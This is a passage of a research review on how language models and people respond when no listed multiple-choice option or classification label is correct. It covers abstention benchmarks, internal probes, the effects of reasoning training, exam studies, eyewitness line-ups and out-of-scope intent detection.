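Góral and colleagues wrote addition problems with numbers of one to three digits and gave two wrong sums as the options. Every prompt included the letter-only instruction. One version also warned that the answer might not be among the options, another added "You must choose exactly one option", and a third added nothing. A model earned credit if it objected to the list or gave the correct sum. For comparison, they also ran the problems with one correct and one wrong option.

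The tests date from August 2024, and newer models have since replaced all the models in the table. The figures are percentages. "Base" models have only been trained to predict text, while the others have also been trained to follow instructions or to give answers that people prefer.

| Model | Correct when listed | Credit, with warning | Credit, nothing added | Credit, told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
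| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| o1-mini | 100.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 18.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100.0 | 28.0 | 2.5 | 15.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100.0 | 99.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100.0 | 97.3 | 64.5 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.4 | 86.4 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.5 | 100.0 | 42.5 | 91.5 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 95.5 |
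| Qwen2-Math-7B, aligned | 89.1 | 53.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, base | 100.0 | 99.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, instruction-tuned | 86.4 | 30.0 | 12.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, aligned | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet provides the clearest evidence that models are following instructions. It rejected 99% of the lists when the prompt included the warning and almost none without it. The one-sentence warning cannot have taught the model to add, so it must already have been able to identify the wrong sums.

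GPT-4o rejected almost nothing, with or without the warning. But the warning appeared next to the instruction to reply with only A or B, so GPT-4o still wasn't allowed to reply with anything else. When Know-No included "none-of-them" as an option for its children's stories, GPT-4o chose it about 80% of the time.

Larger Llama models rejected more lists than the smallest one, which was also worse at the sums. But the scores depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Llama 3.1 405B rejected more lists when told to choose than when the prompt added nothing, which makes little sense if the scores measure judgement. Its score averaged 80.2% over six phrasings of the letter-only instruction, compared with 42.5% for the original phrasing.

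Góral and colleagues repeated the test with 400 MMLU questions and 200 medical exam questions, and reported similar patterns. They conclude that high stakes do not make models more careful. But a wrong answer to an exam question harms nobody, even if the question is about surgery.

A smaller experiment used 50 questions, on subjects such as cleaning with bleach, in which every option was unsafe or plainly wrong. GPT-4o rejected 98% of these lists with the warning, 88% with nothing added and 68% when told to choose. It could therefore disobey an instruction to answer with only a letter, at least where its safety training applied, so its near-zero score on sums is a poor measure of what it could recognise.

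### Absurd options and missing instructions

Base models usually did better than versions with further training. Góral and colleagues see this as a sign that alignment can damage critical judgement. A simpler explanation is that base models are bad at following instructions. In one printed reply, Qwen2-Math-7B calculated that 59 + 63 is 122, noted that 122 was not listed, and then invented and answered further questions, without having considered the instruction and rejected it. The scoring also gave credit for writing the correct sum, which a model that ignores the letter-only rule will often do. Further training does not always lower scores. DeepSeekMath's score fell from 92% to 12% after instruction tuning but rose to 100% after alignment.

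Another version of the test replaced the numbers with random nouns such as "elephant" and "rocket". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked an option every time, while Llama 3.1 405B and the Qwen2-Math model always refused. GPT-4o mini is very unlikely to have mistaken a noun for the answer to a sum, so by far the most likely explanation is that it was following instructions.

The "least incorrect" hypothesis does not fit these sums well either. A model picking the best available answer should usually choose the wrong number closer to the true sum, but the models chose it only about 53% of the time.

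The most direct test was to delete the words "Respond solely with A or B". For one model, which the paper does not name, the share of lists that earned credit rose from 9.1% to 83.6% with nothing else added, and from 0% to 95.5% even though the prompt still contained "You must choose exactly one option". Most of this model's apparent failures disappeared in both cases. With the warning, the share rose only to 39.1%, and it is hard to see why a warning would make rejection less common.

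Reasoning step by step also raised scores sharply, but not every model used the answer it reached. Claude 3 Haiku correctly calculated 122 but then chose 123. Llama 3.1 405B wrote that 122 was missing and that it needed to choose between the two options.

Following instructions explains much less when the prompt explicitly allows rejection. Kim and Jung told models to abstain if no option was correct, but every model still chose an option on some questions it had reliably solved. The decision models in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* could choose "none of the above" on every list, but they rejected far fewer lists from court cases than lists of random options. Since they were allowed to reject both kinds, the difference must come from how hard the wrong options were to recognise.

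### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

A model may also detect that no option is correct and still choose one, for some reason other than following instructions. In Kim and Jung's test, GPT-5-mini sometimes noted that its result was not among the options and still picked a wrong one. Studies of unanswerable questions have found the same behaviour on a larger scale.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five open reasoning models on mathematics problems that a dataset's creators had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. They did so for only 17% to 54% of the problems. Otherwise, they invented the missing fact or repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

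The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model could abstain correctly at one of these points. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use the numbers a model computes internally. By the end of the reasoning, most probes could distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

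A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information. In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) probed models' internal numbers and also changed them. They gave 11 models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, pairs of possible and impossible problems in mathematics and programming. One impossible problem asked for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Before a model wrote anything, a single pattern in its internal numbers gave the impossible problem a higher score than the possible one in about 94% of randomly chosen pairs.

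When Du and Hu strengthened this pattern in four of the models, those models treated problems as invalid more often, and weakening it had the opposite effect. In the clearest cases, the share of replies that changed was 33 to 52 percentage points higher than after a random change of the same size. The effect was strongest in Mistral-7B. Language models did much of the labelling. The pattern was also almost unrelated to the one that makes models refuse harmful requests. This would fit GPT-4o's readiness to refuse dangerous cleaning advice but not false sums, although Du and Hu did not examine GPT-4o.

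Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at how the decision comes about. For ten models, they compared two scores at the moment before the first word:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

Δ compares the model's highest score for any token that would begin an answer with its highest score for a token that would begin a phrase such as "I don't know". A positive Δ means that the model leans towards answering, and the sign of Δ matched whether the model then answered or declined 97.6% of the time. On unanswerable questions, Δ was positive 27% of the time on average.

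The early parts of the models mostly pushed Δ up, and later parts pushed it down, often too weakly. A small classifier that used the relevant parts was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the sign of Δ at deciding when to abstain, and it wrongly abstained 2.5 times less often. The models therefore contained information about answerability that they did not fully use in their decisions.

All three studies used questions with no answer instead of lists with no correct option. A model may find it easier to notice that a price is missing from a word problem than that one of 77 overlapping intents is missing from a list. The studies show that a model can notice a problem without acting on it, but they don't show that models notice a missing label.

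### How reasoning training affects abstention

Many developers now train models to reason at length by rewarding correct final answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that this training can make models worse at abstaining. The benchmark's 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one question, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

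Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which developers had built them, even in mathematics and science, the subjects they had been trained on most. Their written reasoning often included doubts that their final answers left out. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model. Larger Llama models were hardly better than small ones, unlike in the addition test.

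Two reasoning models are weak evidence for a general claim, but later work supports it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The prompt told the models that information might be missing and to abstain if it was. The reasoning versions were still better at answering than at abstaining, while the ordinary versions were better at abstaining. The reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their written reasoning to identify what was missing, but they kept reasoning. These were open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

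*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested larger commercial models on robot instructions, each paired with a picture of the scene. Six models abstained in 41.3% of cases when the instruction mentioned an object that was not there, but in only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to several objects. GPT 5.4 abstained less often as its reasoning effort rose.

These findings seem to contradict Kim and Jung's removal test, where written reasoning helped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reject many more incomplete lists. A difference between the tasks may explain this. Reasoning through a complete arithmetic problem produces a number that the model can look for on the list, but if the problem lacks a fact, more reasoning gives the model more chances to invent one. Classification has no calculation to check, so neither result carries over to it directly.

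### What training to reject changes

Rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a refusal. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, report that standard training with this kind of reward could reduce refusals of unanswerable problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the lost tendency to refuse, with little loss of accuracy.

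Developers can also penalise wrong answers, but a large penalty can teach a model to abstain even when it could answer correctly. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and lost λ points for a wrong answer. By the same break-even rule as for Kim and Jung's scores, answering scores higher on average than abstaining when λ is below *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of being right. The model was right 70.1% of the time at the start, which puts the limit at 2.34. With a penalty four times that limit, it learned to reply "I don't know" to at least 99% of the problems instead of learning which ones it could solve. It abstained even on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training, where answering would still have scored higher on average. Milder incentives can work better. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility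 Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduces wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

Tam and colleagues trained a model on faulty lists. They used MMLU training questions in the same three versions as in their test of 28 models. Llama 3 8B wrote eight answers to each question, and the researchers kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes the right answer in a pair more likely and the wrong one less likely. The comparison model was trained only on questions without "none". The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The training did not include GPQA.

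| Test | "None" option | Comparison model | Trained on "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Absent | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| MMLU | Correct | 28.5 | 57.7 |
| MMLU | Wrong | 64.1 | 54.7 |
| GPQA | Absent | 31.3 | 29.8 |
| GPQA | Correct | 18.2 | 38.9 |
| GPQA | Wrong | 39.0 | 30.0 |

On MMLU, the trained model gained 29 points when "none" was the correct option and lost 9 when "none" was a wrong option. Part of that loss is misleading, because training removed an unearned advantage. Tam and colleagues found that the comparison model avoided "none", so replacing a wrong option with it left only three options and raised the score of a random guess from 25% to 33%.

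The training did more than make the model choose "none" more often on every list. After training, it chose "none" on 57.7% of the MMLU lists where that was right. Where "none" was wrong, it made errors of any kind on only 45.3% of lists, so it chose "none" at least 12 points less often there. We can't draw the same conclusion for GPQA, because the model answered 70% of the questions wrongly when "none" was a wrong option, and many of those answers could have been "none". Marín's ZeroPoint also improved mainly through training on lists without a correct option.

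The method in *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, November 2026) needed only one example, a problem about the cost of a payphone call that left out the price of the first minutes. Li and Gu gave a copy of the model a two-sentence prompt to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it is not. They then used ten small updates to train the original model, without that prompt, to match the copy's word probabilities. They never gave it the right answer or told it that the problem was unanswerable.

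Before training, Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, correctly abstained on 47.0% of the unanswerable test questions. The two-sentence prompt alone raised this to 74.8%, and training on the payphone problem with the price missing raised it to 86.1% without any prompt. After this training, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, and the share on which the model wrongly abstained rose from none to 3.2%. Training on the same problem with the price restored had no such benefit.

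Li and Gu also checked whether training had made the model better at detecting missing information. Probes trained on the original model separated answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training. But training did change how the model used its own reasoning. Before training, it explicitly identified the missing information in nearly four out of five unanswerable cases, but still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those. After training, it did so in 4.5%. For missing facts, at least, this model's main problem was a tendency to answer anyway, which a little training largely removed.

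### Separating the explanations

A better test would use questions that a model always gets right when the correct answer is listed, and mix complete lists with incomplete ones. It would run each list under two prompts, one that requires a listed option and one that also allows "none of these". It would then show the model the question and its chosen option in a new conversation, and ask whether that option is correct.

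A model that was only following instructions should make forced choices under the first prompt but few under the second. A model that cannot detect that the options are wrong should make forced choices under both prompts and later label its choice correct. A model that treats every list as containing an answer would also make them under both, but would later label its choice wrong. The complete lists are needed to identify a model that passes by answering "none" every time.

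The wrong sums and the random nouns fit the first pattern. GPT-5-mini's written reasoning fits the last, as does the behaviour of the reasoning models that identified a missing fact and then invented it. The lists of court cases best fit an inability to recognise wrong options.

The failures on Know-No's bank messages are harder to explain. GPT-4o chose "none-of-them" for only 1.8% of the incomplete lists that included it, so following instructions explains almost none of those failures. But some of the remaining intents may have been defensible answers. Asking GPT-4o separately whether "card delivery estimate" was right for a message about a card's arrival would have shown whether it accepted the label as correct or had only picked the closest one available.

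## What people do when no option is correct

Xu and colleagues' third premise is that people notice when the correct label is missing. Their evidence comes from four readers of children's stories, who dealt correctly with about 95% of the incomplete lists. Larger studies of quizzes, exams, police line-ups and surveys give lower figures. People also pick wrong options, especially when they are unsure of the answer or are instructed to choose.

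### Fifty people and three faulty sums

Góral and colleagues gave people a version of the addition test they had used for models. They recruited 50 participants, aged 17 to 37, through social media. Each participant answered 30 sums with two options each, ten sums each with one-, two- and three-digit numbers. One sum in each group of ten had no correct option. For example, "What is 6 + 8?" came with the options 15 and 16 and an instruction to choose either A or B. Participants typed their replies into a text box, so they could object. Some typed "None" or "C.14", and others typed "B".

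On the 27 ordinary sums, participants averaged 26.5 correct answers, and nobody got fewer than 24. But 14 of the 50 caught none of the three faulty sums. These people could add, so they must have followed the instruction or answered carelessly. The replies don't show which, because participants would type "B" in either case.

The paper's figures for how many faulty sums participants caught overall conflict. It gives an average of 2.02 out of 3, or 67%, but also states that 14 people caught none and 15 missed only one. Even if the other 21 people caught all three, the average would be (15 × 2 + 21 × 3) / 50 = 1.86. Eight people had perfect scores on the whole quiz, and the counts together put the true rate between 45% and 62%. The paper also concludes that over 80% of participants "struggled" with the faulty sums, but that figure apparently covers everyone except the eight with perfect scores,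 including people who caught two out of three.

By any of these figures, people missed at least a third of the faulty sums, though they still did better than the average model.

Góral and colleagues suspect that the same habit affects the data that developers use to train models. Such data often consists of pairs of replies in which a person has marked the better one. They checked 50 mathematical examples from a public dataset by Anthropic and found that over 40% of the preferred replies were wrong. In one pair, the user asks for *z* in the equation 23*z* + 3 = 10. The answer is about 0.30, but the preferred reply gives 0.7 and the other gives 2.6, so the person had no correct option. In another pair, the person preferred 3.16 to the correct answer, 3, as the square root of 9. The 40% therefore includes ordinary mistakes as well as forced choices. People may also prefer a reply without believing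 that it is correct.

### Why the two groups of people behaved differently

The instructions are a likely reason the four readers did so much better. Góral and colleagues told people to choose A or B and never mentioned that both might be wrong. Xu and colleagues asked for "the correct option(s)", and for two thirds of the incomplete lists they also offered "none-of-them" as an answer. Difficulty does not explain the gap, since adding 6 and 8 is at least as easy as answering a question about a children's story.

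The four readers also saw far more questions with no correct option: 75 out of 100, compared with 3 out of 30 in the addition quiz. After a few of these, a reader would start to check whether the answer was there. This could explain why they did well even without a hint, particularly if they had already answered the questions that mentioned "none-of-them". *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* does not give the order of the questions. Góral and colleagues used only three questions with no correct option because people remember earlier questions and spot patterns. With a model, a tester can avoid this by starting a new conversation for every question.

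Effort may matter too. Four people who agree to read 25 stories for a research project probably take more care than people who answer a quiz on social media, although neither paper mentions a reward for correct answers or a penalty for wrong ones.

Chance could also have played a part. If 28% of people never object, as in the addition quiz, a random group of four would include no such person 27% of the time (0.72⁴). So although the best and worst of the four readers differed by only one or two questions out of 25 under each prompt without the correct answer, other people might respond differently.

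### "None of the above" in exams

Students have a reason to take care in exams, and researchers have long studied how they perform when "none of the above" is an option. Questions generally become harder when it is the correct answer. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista, Sinnige-Egger and Fortuna (2014) in which the average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418. That drop of about 20 percentage points is roughly half the 39-point drop that Tam and colleagues measured for their 28 models, though the questions were different.

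Gaps in knowledge probably explain more of the drop for students than for models. If the questions had four options and students guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, an average of 61.4% would mean they knew 48.5% of the answers. By the same reasoning as for the models, gaps in knowledge would then account for 13 points of the students' 20-point drop, compared with 9 points of the models' 39-point drop.

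Pachai's *Evaluating the use of 'none of the above' in multiple choice testing* describes an experiment in an introductory psychology course with about 3,000 students a year. The researchers made five versions of each of two exams and varied five questions in each exam. Each of these questions appeared once in its normal form, once with "none of the above" in place of the correct answer, and once with it in place of each wrong option. One question was why infant monkeys became attached to a surrogate mother, and the correct answer was that it provided the most contact comfort. Students did significantly worse when "none of the above" replaced the correct answer. When it replaced a wrong option, students chose it less often than they chose a good wrong answer.

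These exams do not show whether the students who chose wrongly had known the right answer. *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?* (Little, 2023) describes an experiment by Blendermann, Little and Gray (2020) that comes closer to showing this. Participants answered some trivia questions from memory and others from a list of options. They answered more questions correctly from memory than from lists on which "none" was correct, so some people picked a wrong option although they could have produced the right answer without a list. GPT-3.5 did much the same on arithmetic problems when it calculated the right number and then chose another.

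Little's own four experiments mainly tested whether "none" hurts performance or confidence when it is a wrong option. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 10 (a guess) to 50 (certain). Each experiment also included a few questions on which "none" was correct. The table shows Little's reported percentage of correct answers and average confidence.

| Participants | Correct, no "none" option | Correct, "none" wrong | Correct, "none" right | Confidence, "none" wrong | Confidence, "none" right |
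|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, online trivia | 56 | 53 | 48 | 27.9 | 29.5 |
| Online workers, trivia | 68 | 64 | 59 | 32.0 | 35.7 |
| Psychology class, first experiment | 68 | 68 | 22 | 34.9 | 37.8 |
| Psychology class, second experiment | 66 | 66 | 7 | 33.3 | 31.2 |

Replacing a wrong option with "none" made no significant difference to how many questions people got right, so there is little sign that they chose "none" when a correct option was available. The results for questions on which "none" was correct need more caution, because these were separate questions that may have been harder, and each participant in the first experiment saw only three of them. Still, the psychology students in the second class experiment almost never chose "none" when it was correct, and they were nearly as confident in those answers as in the rest. GPT-4o mini's confidence was also a poor guide to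 whether the correct answer was missing.

### Whether choosing "none" shows knowledge

Test designers disagree about whether "none of the above" belongs in an exam. One objection is that a student can choose it for a bad reason. Gross (1994), whom Pachai quotes, argued that it "rewards examinees with serious knowledge deficiencies or misinformation". One of Little's questions asks for the currency of Korea and lists the yen, won, peso, renminbi and rupee. If "none of the above" replaced the won, a student who believed that Koreans pay in baht would not see it listed, choose "none" and get full marks. GPT-4o got some of its correct rejections the same way, by calculating a wrong number that was not among the options.

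A student might also rule out all the listed currencies without knowing the right one. That takes some knowledge, but less than naming the won. Supporters of the "none" option reply that ordinary lists have a similar weakness, because students can get marks by picking the most plausible answer. Pachai suggests giving a bonus to students who choose "none" and then write down the correct answer, to identify those who know it.

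Another objection applies to questions that ask for the best answer, like some of the medical questions that Bedi and colleagues altered. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls* warns that "none of the above" can turn these into true/false questions, because the student has to compare each option with every possible unlisted answer.

If choosing "none" mostly rewarded ignorance, tests that included it should be worse at separating strong students from weak ones. Researchers check this in part with the reliability coefficient KR-20, which measures whether the same people tend to do well on all the questions:

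$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of questions, *p*ᵢ is the share of people who answer question *i* correctly, and σ² is the variance of the total scores. If success on one question were unrelated to success on another, σ² would equal the sum above it and KR-20 would be zero. The more consistently the same people do well across questions, the closer KR-20 gets to one.

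According to Tam and colleagues, Rich and Johanson (1990) found a reliability (KR-20) of 0.828 for questions without "none" and 0.865 for questions with it, where it was correct half the time. Their discrimination index, which measures how much more often the strongest students answer a question correctly than the weakest, barely differed, at 0.584 without "none" and 0.581 with it. Tam and colleagues still cite the experiment as evidence that "none" can improve discrimination. Pachai found no effect on discrimination, and neither did *Which role play distractors in multiple-choice items*, which compared three versions of a test with 128 students. The option makes exams harder, but there is little evidence that it makes them worse at ranking students.

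Making "none" the correct answer raised the average discrimination index for the 28 models, for example from 0.374 to 0.469 in science and engineering. Strong and weak models therefore differed more on these questions than on the originals. This is some evidence that removal tests measure more than noise, though the index could also have risen because some models choose "none" more readily than others.

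### Line-ups without the culprit

A police line-up has an open label set, since the culprit may not be in it. In 1993, the psychologist Gary Wells described an experiment that closely resembles a removal test. He showed 200 people a staged crime and warned them that the culprit might not be in the line-up. When the six-person line-up included the culprit, 54% of witnesses picked the culprit and 21% picked nobody. Other witnesses saw the same line-up without the culprit. If everyone who would have picked the culprit had instead picked nobody, about 75% of this second group would have picked nobody, but only 32% did. Wells concluded that many witnesses pick whoever looks most like the culprit compared with the others. This relative judgement is like choosing the closest label on a list.

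Fitzgerald, Rubínová and colleagues (2025), in *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*, tested 1,584 students with line-ups of 6, 9 or 12 photographs. Each student watched six short videos of a theft, which usually showed the thief's face from the front for about three seconds. A minute after each video, the student saw a line-up, which contained the thief about half the time. The researchers had warned the students that the thief might be absent. They first asked which person looked most similar to the thief, a relative judgement, and then whether that person was the thief, an absolute one. Some researchers have also separated these two judgements when testing models.

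When the thief was in the line-up, students identified the right person 59.0% of the time. When the thief was absent, they still identified an innocent person 29.9% of the time, even with a warning and a separate yes/no question. Many of the students remembered the face poorly, however, so we can infer little from this result about people who know the answer.

People do much better when they know whom to look for. *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* describes an experiment by Wilcock and Bull in which older participants had to find the Queen of England among six photographs of famous women. The Queen was not in the line-up, and the researchers had warned participants that she might not be. Every participant who saw this line-up rejected it. This result is the clearest support for Xu and colleagues' premise, but it depends on a very familiar face and an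 explicit warning.

The same line of research separates what witnesses recognise from how willing they are to guess. *On the advantages of using AI-generated images of filler faces* explains the method, which treats an identification as the result of several possible steps. A witness recognises the culprit with probability *d*. A witness who does not may pick the culprit because the photograph stands out, for instance because of a tattoo, with probability *b*. Failing that, the witness guesses with probability *g* and picks one of the six people at random. The chance of picking the culprit is then

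$$P = d + (1-d)\left[b + (1-b)\frac{g}{6}\right]$$

Researchers estimate these probabilities from how often witnesses pick the culprit, pick someone else or reject the line-up. Instructions that imply the culprit is present increase guessing. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* describes strong instructions of this kind, which told people that every line-up very likely contained a culprit and that they should choose even if they were uncertain. Instructions that suggest the culprit is probably absent reduce guessing. *On the possible advantages of combining small lineups with instructions* reports that they did so without changing the other probabilities, including the chance of recognising the culprit.

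Warnings therefore affect people at least partly by changing how readily they choose an option. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's response to the warning about faulty sums fits this pattern.

### Opinions about laws that do not exist

Surveys can also include questions that have no sensible answer. In a 1980 study, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether they agreed that the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. No such law existed, but about a third gave an opinion when the interviewer did not offer the option of having none.

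Schuman and Presser (1981) asked people about real legislative bills so obscure that hardly anyone could have known about them. About 30% gave an opinion when the interviewer did not mention "don't know", compared with about 10% when "don't know" was an explicit choice.

People who answer such questions may reasonably assume that an interviewer would not ask about a law that doesn't exist, and guess from its name what it is about. GPT-5-mini made a similar assumption about one of its mathematics questions. But someone who says "don't know" may not have noticed that the law is invented, so that answer doesn't count as a rejection. An opinion also can't be right or wrong in the way that a sum can, so surveys are better evidence of the pressure to answer than of how well people detect a missing option.

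### What a fair comparison would need

To compare people with models fairly, researchers should first check that both can find the correct answer when it is listed. They should give both the same questions and instructions, and the same chance to learn from earlier questions how often the answer is missing. They also need to test enough people to measure how much individuals differ. The table compares four of the studies on these points.

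| Study | Items also given to models | Same instructions | Correct when answer listed | Lists without a correct answer | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* | Yes | Yes | 100% | 75% | 4 |
| Góral and colleagues | Same kind | Nearly | 98% | 10% | 50 |
| Little, first experiment | No | – | 56% | 11% | 41 |
| Fitzgerald and colleagues | No | – | 59% | About 50% | 1,584 |

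(Little tested 48 people but excluded seven who had looked up answers.)

Only the first two studies allow a direct comparison with models, and both used tasks that people find very easy. Góral and colleagues come closest to a fair test, because they had more participants and gave them less chance to learn that answers were often missing. But they told people to "choose either A or B" and models to "respond solely with A or B", and the second wording rules out an objection more firmly. Three faulty sums per person are also too few to distinguish someone who never objects from someone who happened to miss all three.

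Smaller differences take more people to detect. Telling a 90% rejection rate from an 80% one with reasonable certainty takes about 200 independent answers from each side, which means 200 people if each person sees only one incomplete list. Four people answering 50 questions each would also give 200 answers, but would show little about how much people vary.

For bank messages, the participants would also need to know what the 77 intents mean. Staff who sort such messages every day would be a better comparison than members of the public, who might reject a correct label because its name was unclear. Researchers could give models the same written definitions as the staff and ask each model all the questions in one conversation, so that it too could detect that some questions had no correct option.

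## Inputs that fit none of the labels in practical classification

In practice, label lists are often incomplete even when no one has deleted a label. Customers rarely know which requests a company's system supports, so some ask for things its designers left out. An assistant may get a task that none of its software tools can do, and a court may hear a complaint and find no violation.

Researchers in image recognition described the problem long before LLMs. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues noted that almost all tests were "closed set", meaning that a system knew every test category from its training. They argued that "open set" recognition was more realistic, because a system in use encounters categories it has never seen.

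For requests written in words, the same task is usually called out-of-scope detection. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) released CLINC150 to test it. Besides requests for its 150 intents, the dataset has 1,200 that a user might reasonably make but match none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Some of these came from paid workers who had tried to write a request for a listed intent and missed. Others came from prompts on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of the requests from prompts meant to produce out-of-scope requests were out of scope, so the researchers had to check them carefully against the full list of intents.

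In a 2019 study, BERT was trained on 100 examples of each intent and 100 out-of-scope examples, which formed a 151st class. It classified 96.9% of the in-scope requests correctly but caught only 40.3% of the out-of-scope ones. With 250 out-of-scope examples it caught 59.2%, and the best system caught 66.0%. So LLMs are not the only classifiers that score well on listed categories but reject other inputs poorly. Conventional classifiers did the same, even when they had a rejection class and examples to learn it from.

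How much this matters depends on how many inputs fit no label. The share is 18% in CLINC150's test set, but the researchers chose that number. It can be much higher in real traffic. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a test set called PowerPlay11, a collection of messages to a gaming company's live chatbot. About 68% of them matched no intent. On BANKING77, always replying "none" would have beaten GPT-4o once the share passed 42%, and PowerPlay11 is well above that. However, a list of intents that misses two thirds of what customers want is also badly designed.

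### The number of intents and how close they are

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Known*, tested how the number of listed intents affects rejection. They gave ChatGPT between 5 and 40 intents from BANKING77 and told it to answer "unknown" if none fitted. The out-of-scope messages always came from 20 other BANKING77 intents. For comparison, they trained a conventional system, UniNL, on the listed intents. The table gives percentages.

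| Listed intents | ChatGPT, out-of-scope caught | ChatGPT, in-scope correct | UniNL, out-of-scope caught | UniNL, in-scope correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.6 | 96.4 | 90.9 | 78.4 |
| 10 | 51.7 | 86.9 | 89.1 | 74.6 |
| 20 | 48.5 | 74.8 | 87.9 | 73.2 |
| 30 | 30.6 | 74.3 | 78.1 | 82.5 |
| 40 | 31.9 | 67.3 | 77.3 | 86.9 |

As the list grew, ChatGPT's rejection rate for out-of-scope messages fell by 41 points, and its accuracy on in-scope messages fell by 29 points.

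Showing ChatGPT five examples of each intent helped it reject out-of-scope messages when the list of intents was short, but barely helped when it was long. The share it caught rose from 72.6% to 88.9% with 5 intents and from 48.5% to 65.8% with 20, but only from 31.9% to 32.8% with 40. Even with 40 intents, ChatGPT with examples classified 86.8% of the in-scope messages correctly, as many as UniNL. Switching to a stronger model without examples also improved in-scope accuracy far more than rejection. With 20 intents, GPT-4 classified 87.5% of the in-scope messages correctly, 13 points more than ChatGPT, but caught 49.5% of the out-of-scope messages, only one point more.

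The length of the list is only part of the explanation. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, similarity between intents apparently did more harm than the number of them. They listed half of the intents in each dataset and used messages from the rest as out-of-scope. That makes about 38 listed intents for BANKING77, all from one bank, and 75 for CLINC150, spread over ten areas of life such as travel and cooking. ChatGPT caught 22.2% of the out-of-scope messages in BANKING77 and 37.3% in CLINC150, although the CLINC150 list was about twice as long.

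Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024), in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, varied the number of intents and their breadth separately. They started with 20 narrow intents and merged up to five related ones at a time into broader intents. Then they built lists of one to five intents and measured how well each model separated in-scope from out-of-scope queries. The LLMs did worse with more intents and with broader ones. Breadth hardly affected how often they chose the right intent for an in-scope query, so the difficulty is specific to rejecting out-of-scope queries, which can more easily appear to fit a broad label.

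The same study shows that a single rejection rate means little. Claude 3 Haiku caught 96% of the out-of-scope queries in a shopping dataset with 8 intents, but only 4% in another dataset with 13. The 4% is 2 queries out of 56, and the example queries in the prompt came from a different source than the test queries.

### A newer model with 150 intents

All of these LLMs are old. A more recent result, with a long list of labels, is much better. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, all 150 CLINC150 intents with no examples and allowed it to answer "out of scope". They compared it with RoBERTa, which they had trained on 15,000 labelled requests and 250 out-of-scope ones.

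| | Out-of-scope caught | In-scope correct | All requests correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.6% | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| RoBERTa | 58.1% | 96.0% | 89.1% |

Haiku achieved this while wrongly rejecting few in-scope requests. The paper's F1 scores for the out-of-scope class (85.0 for Haiku and 73.0 for RoBERTa) imply that Haiku wrongly rejected about 3.5% of them, compared with about 0.2% for RoBERTa. Most of Haiku's in-scope errors therefore came from confusing one listed intent with another.

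The two models tie overall because 18% of the test requests are out of scope. By the expected-accuracy formula used earlier for Know-No, Haiku would score higher if more than about 20% of requests were out of scope, and RoBERTa would score higher if fewer were.

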